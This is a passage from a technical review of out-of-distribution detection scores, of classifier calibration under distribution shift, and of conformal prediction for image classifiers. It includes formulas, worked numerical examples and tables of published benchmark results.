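$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\big)$$

where $S(x;T)$ is the maximum softmax probability at temperature $T$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. To a first approximation, this raises $\log S$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tended to be larger for in-distribution images, so the change lifts their scores more. The detector applies its threshold to the score of the altered image.

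With a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on patches cropped from Tiny-ImageNet. The gain was much smaller when the unfamiliar images resembled the training images. In one test, where the network learned 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and the other 20 served as OOD, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

ODIN also needs tuning. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each test dataset, using 1,000 OOD images from that dataset. An operator who doesn't know what kinds of OOD images will appear can't do this. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

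### Mahalanobis distance: how far the features are from each class

Softmax confidence depends on which side of a class boundary an image falls and how far from it, so an image can be very far from all the training data and still get a high confidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured distance from the training data directly. Write $h(x)$ for the features of an image. The method averages the features of the training images in each class to get a mean $\mu_c$, and estimates one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread around these means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

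$$D(x) = \min_c \,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

A large distance marks the image as unusual. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ adjusts for features varying more in some directions than in others. If the variance is 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a point 2 units from the mean has a squared distance of 1 if it lies along the first axis and 16 if it lies along the second.

Lee and colleagues also changed the pixels slightly, as in ODIN, and combined distances from several layers. These additions produced most of the gain over MSP. In one test, a ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10, and images of house numbers served as the OOD data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, MSP caught 32.5% of the house numbers, ODIN caught 86.6% and the plain Mahalanobis distance caught 54.5%. Changing the pixels raised the Mahalanobis result to 92.3%, and using all the layers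 as well raised it to 96.4%.

These figures come from detectors tuned on OOD images. Lee and colleagues repeated the tests after tuning on adversarial images, which are normal photographs altered to fool the classifier. The Mahalanobis detector then caught 75.8% of the house numbers and ODIN only 40.3%. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN caught 12.2%, less than MSP's 20.3%. The choice of tuning images therefore matters a good deal, at least when they differ in kind from the images the detector will be used on.

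### Outlier exposure: showing the network unfamiliar images

The scores so far leave the trained network unchanged. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead trained the network to be unsure about images from outside its classes. Their method needs a large, varied collection of outlier images and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

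where $x$ is a labelled training image, $x'$ is an outlier and $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images. The first term is the ordinary log loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With three classes, it equals 1.10 for equal probabilities and 1.84 for the earlier probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. After training, the detector uses MSP as before.

The outliers came from a huge collection of small web images for the CIFAR networks, and from ImageNet's larger 22,000-class version for a network that recognises types of place. Test outliers came from other datasets. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100 and from 66.5% to 90.6% for places. (The paper's FPR95 has the opposite meaning from the one used here: it is the share of normal images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the outliers.)

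A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis, which are quite different from those photographs. This generalisation depended on varied outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used photographs distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier.

### Maximum logit and energy: keeping the size of the scores

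With many similar classes, MSP has another weakness. A network that knows dozens of dog breeds may spread its probability over several of them, and the top probability is then low even though the photograph is perfectly familiar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, suggested using the largest logit instead:

$$S_{\max}(x) = \max_k z_k(x)$$

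On CIFAR-10 the change barely affected AUROC, which rose from 90.1% to 90.2%. On Places365, which has 365 types of scene, average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. But results for an ImageNet network were mixed, with AUROC rising from 80% to 87% on photographs of textures and falling from 89% to 79% on one kind of random noise. The maximum logit also suits models that can give one image several labels, whose outputs don't pass through a softmax. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) still describes it as a strong baseline.

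Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used all the logits. They defined the energy of an image as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}$$

and treated high energy as a sign of an unfamiliar image. The sum is the denominator of the softmax, so the logarithm of the confidence is

$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = \max_k z_k(x) + E(x).$$

For familiar images, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two partly cancel when the confidence is calculated. The logits (3, 1, 0) and (−7, −9, −10) both give a confidence of 0.84, but their energies are −3.17 and 6.83. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.2 and −7.1.

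Across six OOD datasets, the energy score lowered average FPR95 for a CIFAR-10 network from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the textures dataset, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% while AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Log loss doesn't fix the level of an image's energy, since adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the loss. This leaves a gap in Liu and colleagues' argument that energy is aligned with the density of the training data because training pushes down the energy of training images. Networks usually produce larger logits for familiar images, which is useful but doesn't seem to be guaranteed.

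Energy can also replace MSP when training with outliers. Liu and colleagues added a penalty when a training image had energy above one limit or an outlier had energy below another. This lowered average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution to this training problem ranks images the same way as a classifier that separates the training images from the outliers. The choice of outliers therefore matters, because the ideal solution is undefined for an image unlike either set.

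### ReAct: clipping unusually strong features

Large logits can also mislead. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, looked at the features of an ImageNet network and found that OOD images often produced very high values in a few of them, while in-distribution images gave fairly even values. These few features can push up a logit and make the image look familiar. ReAct caps every feature at a limit $c$ and recomputes the logits:

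$$\bar{h}_j(x) = \min(h_j(x), c), \qquad \bar{z}(x) = \mathbf{W}^\top \bar{h}(x) + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the weights and offsets of the last layer. The detector then computes the energy from the new logits. Suppose the limit is 1 and a feature with a weight of 0.5 for "car" has a value of 6. Without the cap it adds 3 to the logit for "car", and with the cap it adds 0.5.

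The cap is usually set at the 90th percentile of the features on in-distribution images. For a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, this reduced average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%. Accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid that loss by using the original features to label the images it accepts. With the cap at the 65th percentile, FPR95 rose to 74.6%, worse than with no cap. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise, so they did not need real OOD images. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell only slightly, from 35.6% to 32.9%.

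### Nearest neighbours: distance without a bell curve

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in feature space. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption, and a statistical test rejected it. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape. It scales each feature vector to length one, $u(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image:

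$$r_k(x) = \lVert u(x) - u_{(k)} \rVert$$

where $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the scaled training vectors. A large distance marks the image as unusual.

In one ImageNet experiment, scaling the feature vectors to the same length lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points. In-distribution images tend to have longer feature vectors, so two of them can be far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction. After scaling, the distance between them depends only on direction.

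On CIFAR-10, with the same ordinarily trained network, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 38.0% for energy. With a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, its FPR95 was about 54% after ordinary training and 38.5% after supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images in the same class. Capping the features as in ReAct lowered the 38.5% to about 26%. The method has to store features of training images, but a random 1% of the ImageNet training set worked about as well as all of it.

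### ViM: adding what the logits leave out

The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, and some of the information in the features is lost. In a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet, this layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits. If an image is unusual only in those directions, scores based on logits or probabilities cannot detect it. Scores based on distance or direction in feature space can, but some of them do not use information about which class the image resembles.

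Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the two sources. Their method, virtual-logit matching, works in three steps:

1. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most. The part of a new feature vector outside these directions is the residual, $r(x)$. (The method first shifts the origin of feature space so that the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ drop out.)
2. It turns the length of the residual into an extra logit, $\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$. The constant $\alpha$ makes the extra logit as large, on average over training images, as the largest real logit.
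3. It applies the softmax to all $K + 1$ logits. The probability of the extra class is the OOD score:

$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)} + e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}$$

An image with logits of 3, 1 and 0 and an extra logit of 1 scores 0.10. If the extra logit is 6, the score is 0.94, even though the classifier's confidence is 0.84 in both cases. The score ranks images in the same order as $\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert + E(x)$, so ViM is the energy score plus a term for the residual.

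With BiT, a large ResNet-type model, on ImageNet, ViM averaged 90.9% AUROC over four OOD datasets, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method. The residual alone did well on textures but less well on iNaturalist, where detection depends on fine differences between species. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker iNaturalist result to the residual's lack of class information.

### What each score needs

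The scores differ in what an operator must have to use them, and this also determines whether an auditor can compute them from stored outputs. Setting a threshold for any of them requires some in-distribution images.

| Score | For each new image | Beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | Nothing more |
| ODIN | The image, logits and gradients through the network | OOD images for tuning |
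| Mahalanobis distance | Features; also the image and gradients if it changes the pixels | Features and labels of training images; tuning images for the full version |
| Outlier exposure | Probabilities | Outlier images and further training |
| Maximum logit, energy | Logits | Nothing more |
| ReAct | Features | Last-layer weights and typical feature values |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | Features of training images |
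| ViM | Features and logits | Last-layer weights and features of training images |

### The same scores on ImageNet

Many of the early results came from CIFAR, and some did not carry over to larger problems. *ReAct* and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* tested six scores on the same 50-layer ResNet, trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet. The OOD images came from iNaturalist, two scene datasets (SUN and Places) and a texture dataset. The first five columns give FPR95 and the last gives average AUROC, all as percentages. The nearest-neighbour row uses 1% of the training images.

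| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 82.0 |
| ODIN | 47.7 | 60.2 | 67.9 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 87.4 | 55.5 |
| Energy | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 86.2 |
| ReAct with energy | 20.4 | 24.2 | 33.9 | 47.3 | 31.4 | 93.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.1 | 69.5 | 77.1 | 11.6 | 54.3 | 84.6 |

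The Mahalanobis distance, the strongest method in the 2018 tests, performed close to chance here. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the large number of classes, which makes the method's bell-curve assumption less plausible. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method's FPR95 on iNaturalist was only 17.6% when the network was a vision transformer with the same 1,000 classes. The nearest-neighbour score was by far the best on textures but worse than MSP on iNaturalist and Places. No score is best everywhere, and the ranking depends on both the network and the choice of OOD images.

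By 2025 researchers were applying these scores to networks pretrained on much larger collections. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the nearest-neighbour score to features from DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels, with no further training. Average FPR95 on the same four OOD collections was 29.3%, about half that of the ordinary ResNet. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four. Better features therefore improved detection more than training on the classes of interest did, although it is less clear what counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on so many images.

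Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) also returned to Lee and colleagues' idea of using several layers, testing it on seven kinds of pretrained network in *Mysteries of the Deep*. The last layer was the best single layer for most of them. Averaging scores over a few layers helped CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but made little difference to vision transformers trained with ordinary labels.

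For CLIP they used a score related to MSP that applies a softmax to the similarities between an image and a short description of each class. Their method chose the combination of layers whose scores on normal images were most concentrated, so it needed no OOD images to make the choice. With ImageNet as the in-distribution set, it lowered average FPR95 from 45.6% to 29.0% for one version of CLIP and from 42.3% to 30.7% for another. For the second version, however, FPR95 on the SUN scenes rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

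## From 2019: what happens to calibration when the images change

An OOD score can flag the deer, but it is less helpful for a car photographed in fog. One of the classifier's labels still fits that photograph, so the system needs a label with a reliable confidence. The 2017 experiments fitted the temperature on held-out images from the same source as the test images. Fog changes both the logits and the accuracy, and not necessarily by matching amounts.

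Suppose a classifier gives every clean image logits of 4, 2 and 0 in some order, and its accuracy is 66.5%. A temperature of 2 makes its confidence 66.5% as well. Then suppose fog shrinks the logits to 3, 1.5 and 0 and lowers accuracy to 45%. Confidence falls only to 59%, so the classifier is overconfident by 14 percentage points. A temperature of about 4.4 would correct this, but finding it requires labelled foggy images.

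### Clean temperatures on distorted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how calibration changes when the images change. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as Gaussian blur, to the test images at five levels of severity each, leaving the correct labels unchanged. They compared the uncorrected network, temperature scaling fitted on clean images, and several methods that average many predictions. Two of the averaging methods did well on both datasets.

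A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities. Suppose three networks look at a foggy photograph and give car, bicycle and pedestrian these probabilities:

- 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05
- 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05
- 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30

The averages are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. The ensemble says "car" with confidence 0.53, although the three networks had an average confidence of 0.78. If all three had agreed, averaging would have left the confidence where it was. In general, for $M$ networks,

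$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{mk} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{mk},$$

so averaging can lower confidence but never raise it above the members' average.

Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, then leaves all units on once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random after training, runs the same image through the network many times and averages the results. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 passes per image for dropout and ten networks for the ensemble. An ensemble multiplies both computation and storage by the number of networks, while dropout multiplies only computation.

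The table gives ECE in percent over the 80 distorted versions of each test set. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
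| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted images, but its ECE rose steeply as the distortion became more severe. It was still better than no correction on both datasets. In a test on predicting ad clicks, however, it made calibration worse, raising median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, report that temperature scaling raised ECE from 25.8% to 36.2% on distorted Tiny-ImageNet images. This can happen if the network is underconfident on the clean images. The fitted temperature is then below 1, which also raises confidence on the distorted images, where the network is often wrong. On satellite images with a geographic shift, however, temperature scaling cut ECE from 41.9% to 5.7%. Temperature scaling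 may therefore greatly improve calibration on shifted images or worsen it, and the result on clean images doesn't show which.

Having more weights did not alone explain the ensemble's advantage. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, its calibration under medium and strong distortion did not improve. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one. Dropout did less well on Brier score than on ECE. Its median Brier score on distorted ImageNet images was 0.754, worse than the uncorrected network's 0.733. Variational inference, another averaging method, learns a distribution over weights instead of single values. It was the best method under shift on handwritten digits, but the researchers found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

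### Newer networks and the 2017 picture

The ResNets in that benchmark are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. By 2021 some of the most accurate classifiers used other designs. A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with simpler, fully connected layers.

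*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared ViT and MLP-Mixer with five convolutional or mixed model families on ImageNet and four shifted test sets. The shifted sets contained distorted images, newly collected photographs, artistic renditions of the classes, and photographs selected because they were hard for a ResNet. ViT and MLP-Mixer were among the best calibrated families on ordinary ImageNet, both before and after temperature scaling. Their ECE still rose as distortion increased, but more slowly than the other families' did.

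In these results, the 2017 trend for newer and more accurate networks to be worse calibrated no longer held in general, and the link between size and overconfidence was weaker. Within most families, larger networks still had slightly higher ECE on clean images after temperature scaling, but they were usually better calibrated on heavily distorted images.

The cause is less clear. ViT and MLP-Mixer had also been pretrained on very large labelled datasets before training on ImageNet, which might explain their advantage. To check, the researchers pretrained BiT, a ResNet-type family, on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For one 50-layer version, ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, so the amount of pretraining data doesn't seem to account for the difference between families. The researchers suspected the architecture but did not test this by varying the architecture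 alone.

Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of correcting a network and found that good calibration on clean images usually doesn't carry over to changed ones. The 2021 study, which compared different networks, found that it largely does. A reasonable reading of these seemingly conflicting results is that calibration on clean images is useful for choosing between architectures but a poor basis for choosing a correction.

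Accuracy may be worth looking at before calibration in that choice. The 2021 study compared two BiT networks in a system that could decline to answer at a fixed cost. One had an error rate 8 points lower than the other but an ECE 0.9 points higher. The more accurate network had a lower overall cost at every cost ratio tested, as long as the system declined no more than about 70% of images.

### Eight tasks with natural shifts

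Artificial blur and noise are convenient because the correct labels are already known, but a new hospital or camera changes images in other ways. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with these more realistic shifts.

| Task | Classes | Training source | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
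| Living17 | 17 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Entity30 | 30 | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Camera-trap animals | 182 | One set of locations | New locations |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
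| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | EyePACS collection | Two collections from other countries |
| Breast density | 4 | One type of mammography image | Five other scanners and one other image type |

Several of these shifts also change how common each class is. For each task, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four or five pretrained models, including DINOv2 and CLIP. They used five training losses: ordinary log loss, label smoothing, focal loss, entropy regularisation (which penalises concentrated probabilities), and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation.

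They then applied ten post-hoc calibrators, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression and two methods designed for distribution shift. Of those two, energy-based scaling gives each image its own temperature, calculated from its energy. Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature according to how far the image's features are from those of its nearest neighbours.

Energy-based scaling had an advantage over the ordinary calibrators because it is fitted partly on images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures. Roschewitz and colleagues gave the other calibrators the same images. To fit a temperature, they added texture photographs equal to about 10% of the calibration set, gave each a target probability of $1/K$ for every class, and minimised log loss over the combined set.

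In the earlier example, the true class had an average logit of 3.15 across 1,000 clean images, and the best temperature was 2. Suppose we add 100 texture photographs that also receive logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their targets weight the three classes equally, so their average logit is 2, which lowers the overall average to 3.05 and raises the best temperature to about 2.27. Confidence on the foggy photographs drops from 59% to 56%, closer to their accuracy of 45%. Confidence on clean photographs also drops, from 66.5% to 63%, although accuracy there is still 66.5%.

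In the experiments, for single models trained from random weights, calibrators that used texture photographs gave the best calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks. Temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as energy-based scaling, and when all the calibrators used textures, the differences between them were not statistically significant. The textures helped even with medical scans, which look nothing like them. But in-distribution calibration got worse, sometimes substantially, on several tasks, including the X-rays and the eye images.

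The 10% figure should be treated with some caution. Roschewitz and colleagues chose it after comparing how different amounts performed on both familiar and shifted images, and the best amount varied by task. An operator with no labelled shifted images can't repeat that comparison.

Changing the training loss mattered mainly when no post-hoc correction followed. Among uncorrected models trained from random weights, those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of models trained the ordinary way. After post-hoc correction, no loss was consistently better than ordinary log loss. Density-aware calibration helped substantially with mammograms, worsened some results on tissue slides and had little effect on several other tasks.

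Pretrained models were much better calibrated under shift than models trained from random weights, whichever correction was applied afterwards. This may still be consistent with the 2021 finding that more pretraining made no difference, because the smallest amount of pretraining in that test was all 1.3 million ImageNet images, and it used ordinary ImageNet test images. Living17 has fewer than 38,000 training images, so a model that starts from random weights has much less to learn from.

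Pretraining may also explain why the two studies disagree about the effect of model size. Roschewitz and colleagues found that larger models tended to be worse calibrated when they started from random weights. A vision transformer of the same size that started from DINOv2's weights was better calibrated, so its advantage came from the pretraining.

### Why ensembles need a different recipe

Ensembles of three models were better calibrated on shifted images than their individual members, with every correction tested. Adding texture photographs to the calibration set helped single models, but it often worsened the calibration of ensembles on shifted images, and even more so on in-distribution ones. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member and then averaging their predictions worked best on shifted images. Averaging first and correcting afterwards gave better in-distribution calibration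 on most tasks.

The inequality above may explain this. If every member is calibrated, the members' average confidence equals their average accuracy. Averaging their probabilities lowers confidence wherever they disagree, and the ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, so it tends to be underconfident on familiar images. On shifted images, where each member is overconfident, the same reduction helps correct the overconfidence. On texture photographs, every member is already less confident, and averaging can lower confidence too far.

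Fine-tuning pretrained networks, scaling each one with its own temperature and averaging their predictions gave the best calibration overall. This combination suits operators who can run several models. With only one model, adding unrelated images is an alternative that needs few extra resources, if some underconfidence on familiar images is acceptable.

### Corrections that use the new images

None of the methods so far uses information about the new images. Operators often have many unlabeled ones, and several corrections try to use them. Most of these corrections assume strict covariate shift, in which $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed.

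Suppose 90% of the calibration images show streets by day and 10% show them at night. Among labels with confidence 0.80, 82% of the daytime ones and 62% of the night ones are right. Overall accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.82 + 0.1 \times 0.62 = 0.80$, so the model is calibrated at that confidence. If half the deployment images show streets at night, accuracy at the same confidence falls to 0.72.

Importance weighting corrects for the new mix by giving each labelled calibration image the weight $P_{\text{new}}(x)/P_{\text{old}}(x)$ before fitting the temperature. The weight is 5/9 for daytime images and 5 for night images. The method becomes unstable when some weights are very large, because a few images then dominate the fit. It also can't correct for night images if the calibration set contains none.

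Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, start from the observation that the two sets of images don't need to have the same mix. In the example, calibration would survive the change if day and night images with the same confidence were equally likely to be labelled correctly. They prove that this is the general condition. Under covariate shift, calibration carries over exactly when the images at each confidence level have the same average true probability in both sets:

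$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[P(y \mid x) \mid \mathbf{p}(x) = \mathbf{q}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[P(y \mid x) \mid \mathbf{p}(x) = \mathbf{q}\big].$$

Their method adds a penalty for violating this condition to the training loss. The true $P(y \mid x)$ is unknown, so an extra output layer estimates it from the labelled original images. Training also needs unlabelled images from the new source. The 2023 proposal with a similar name only chooses a temperature.

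One test applied networks trained on ImageNet photographs to ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same 1,000 classes. The table gives ECE in percent. "Blended images" is PseudoCal, which mixes existing images to create artificial stand-ins for the new ones. The last column shows the ECE achievable with labels for the sketches.

| Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Importance weighting | Blended images | Expectation consistency loss | With sketch labels |
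|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 17.3 | 14.6 | 1.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 58.4 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Temperature scaling removed almost none of the calibration error here. The vision transformer had the lowest ECE of the three uncorrected networks, but 55.8% is still very poor, so the favourable 2021 results for this architecture don't extend to every shift or training procedure. The new loss cut the error by more than three quarters, only a little more than the blended images did, and left an ECE of 12% to 15%, compared with under 2% when labels were available. On a harder transfer, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Dong and colleagues lowered one ResNet's ECE from 68.2% to 36.8%. The extra output layer is a likely weakness because it learns from the original images and may be wrong about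 the new ones.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for new images by assuming that shifts mostly affect fine detail, such as noise and texture, while broad shapes stay recognisable. Their method removes fine detail from some of the training images. If a training step would make calibration on the unfiltered images worse, the method removes the part of the step responsible. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, this lowered ECE from 23.5% to 9.0%, compared with 17.2% for temperature scaling. On distorted Tiny-ImageNet it reached 12.4%, but mixup, an older technique that trains on blends of two images, did better, at 11.8%.

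### When the classes become more or less common

A new clinic may have more sick patients as well as a different camera. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses label shift, in which class frequencies change but the images within each class look the same as before. Unlike covariate shift, label shift keeps $P(x \mid y)$ fixed, so $P(y \mid x)$ generally changes.

*Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of retinal photographs, in which 33% and 46% of the images showed the disease. If the collections differed only in how common the disease was, then by Bayes' rule an image with a correct probability of 0.50 in the first would have a probability of 0.63 in the second. Even a perfect calibrator for the first collection would therefore give probabilities that were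 too low on the second.

The collections probably differed in other ways too. Verma and colleagues corrected the confidence of nine models with isotonic regression, fitted on held-out images from the first collection. After correction, ECE was between 3.9% and 7.2% on other images from that collection. On the second collection, it was between 15.0% and 22.1% before correction and between 7.3% and 14.2% after. The correction still helped there, but it left considerably more calibration error than on the first collection. The second collection had only 366 images, so its individual figures are imprecise.

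Each correction depends on something about the new images that an operator may be unable to check without labels:

| Correction | What it needs | What it assumes about the new images |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted on original images | Labelled original images | Labels at each confidence are right as often as before |
| Temperature fitted with unrelated images added | Labelled original images and unrelated images | The model is more overconfident than before |
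| Deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout | Several networks or passes | Predictions disagree more where they are more often wrong |
| Importance weighting | Labelled original and unlabelled new images | $P(y \mid x)$ is unchanged, and every kind of new image also occurs among the originals |
| Blended images | Artificial stand-ins for the new images | The stand-ins resemble the new images |
| Expectation consistency loss | Retraining with unlabelled new images | $P(y \mid x)$ is unchanged, and the extra layer estimates it well |
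| Removing fine detail in training | Retraining | The shift mainly affects fine detail |
| Label-shift correction | An estimate of the new class frequencies | $P(x \mid y)$ is unchanged |

### Conformal prediction: sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of repairing the probability of one label, it returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 80% or 95%. The procedure needs $n$ labelled calibration images that the network did not train on:

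1. For each calibration image, compute the score $s_i = 1 - p_{i y_i}$, where $p_{i y_i}$ is the probability the model gave to the true class. A high score means the model did badly.
2. To miss the true label at most a share $\alpha$ of the time, sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat{q}$.
3. For a new image, return every class with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$.

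Suppose nine calibration images have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.16, 0.25, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95, and the target is 80%. The position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so $\hat{q}$ is the eighth score, 0.70, and the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30. A photograph with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 gets the set {car}, and one with probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 gets {car, bicycle}.

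The guarantee comes from a counting argument about ten scores, the nine already computed and the new image's, which is still unknown. If the ten images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. In eight of those cases it is no higher than $\hat{q}$, so the set contains the true label. Independent images from a single source are exchangeable. The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, although a poor model will tend to produce large sets.

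The 80% is an average over all images, so if a quarter of them are taken at night, coverage can be 90% by day and 50% at night. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with one small set can be noticeably higher or lower.

The counting argument no longer holds in fog, because the true class tends to get a lower probability, which makes the new score more likely to fall in the top ranks than in the others. If the true class gets a probability below 0.30 in 40% of foggy photographs, the sets contain the right label only 60% of the time, although the stated rate is still 80%. For the deer, coverage is zero, because no set of known classes contains the right answer. The set may still contain just one label, which looks like a confident prediction.

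Under covariate shift, importance weights on the calibration scores can restore the guarantee, but only if the operator knows the correct weights. Fresh labelled images from the new source are a more dependable remedy. The guarantee requires the calibration images to match the new ones, but the training images can differ. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) considers training data whose class frequencies differ from those of the calibration and test data. It suggests using part of the labelled calibration sample to improve the model's probabilities and the rest for the conformal step.

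## From 2019: how far the calibration error itself can be trusted

Researchers have mostly judged temperature scaling, ensembles and new training losses by ECE, usually with 15 bins of equal width. The true calibration error compares confidence with accuracy at every exact confidence value. ECE approximates it from a limited number of images, using bins the analyst chose. From 2019, several groups showed that this approximation can be too low or too high, and that the true error is also awkward to measure.

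The simplest case is a model that gives one probability per image, such as the probability that a photograph shows a pedestrian. ECE then compares the mean probability in each bin with the share of photographs in that bin that show a pedestrian. Top-label calibration is the same problem, except that the event is the model's top label being correct.

### How the bins change the result

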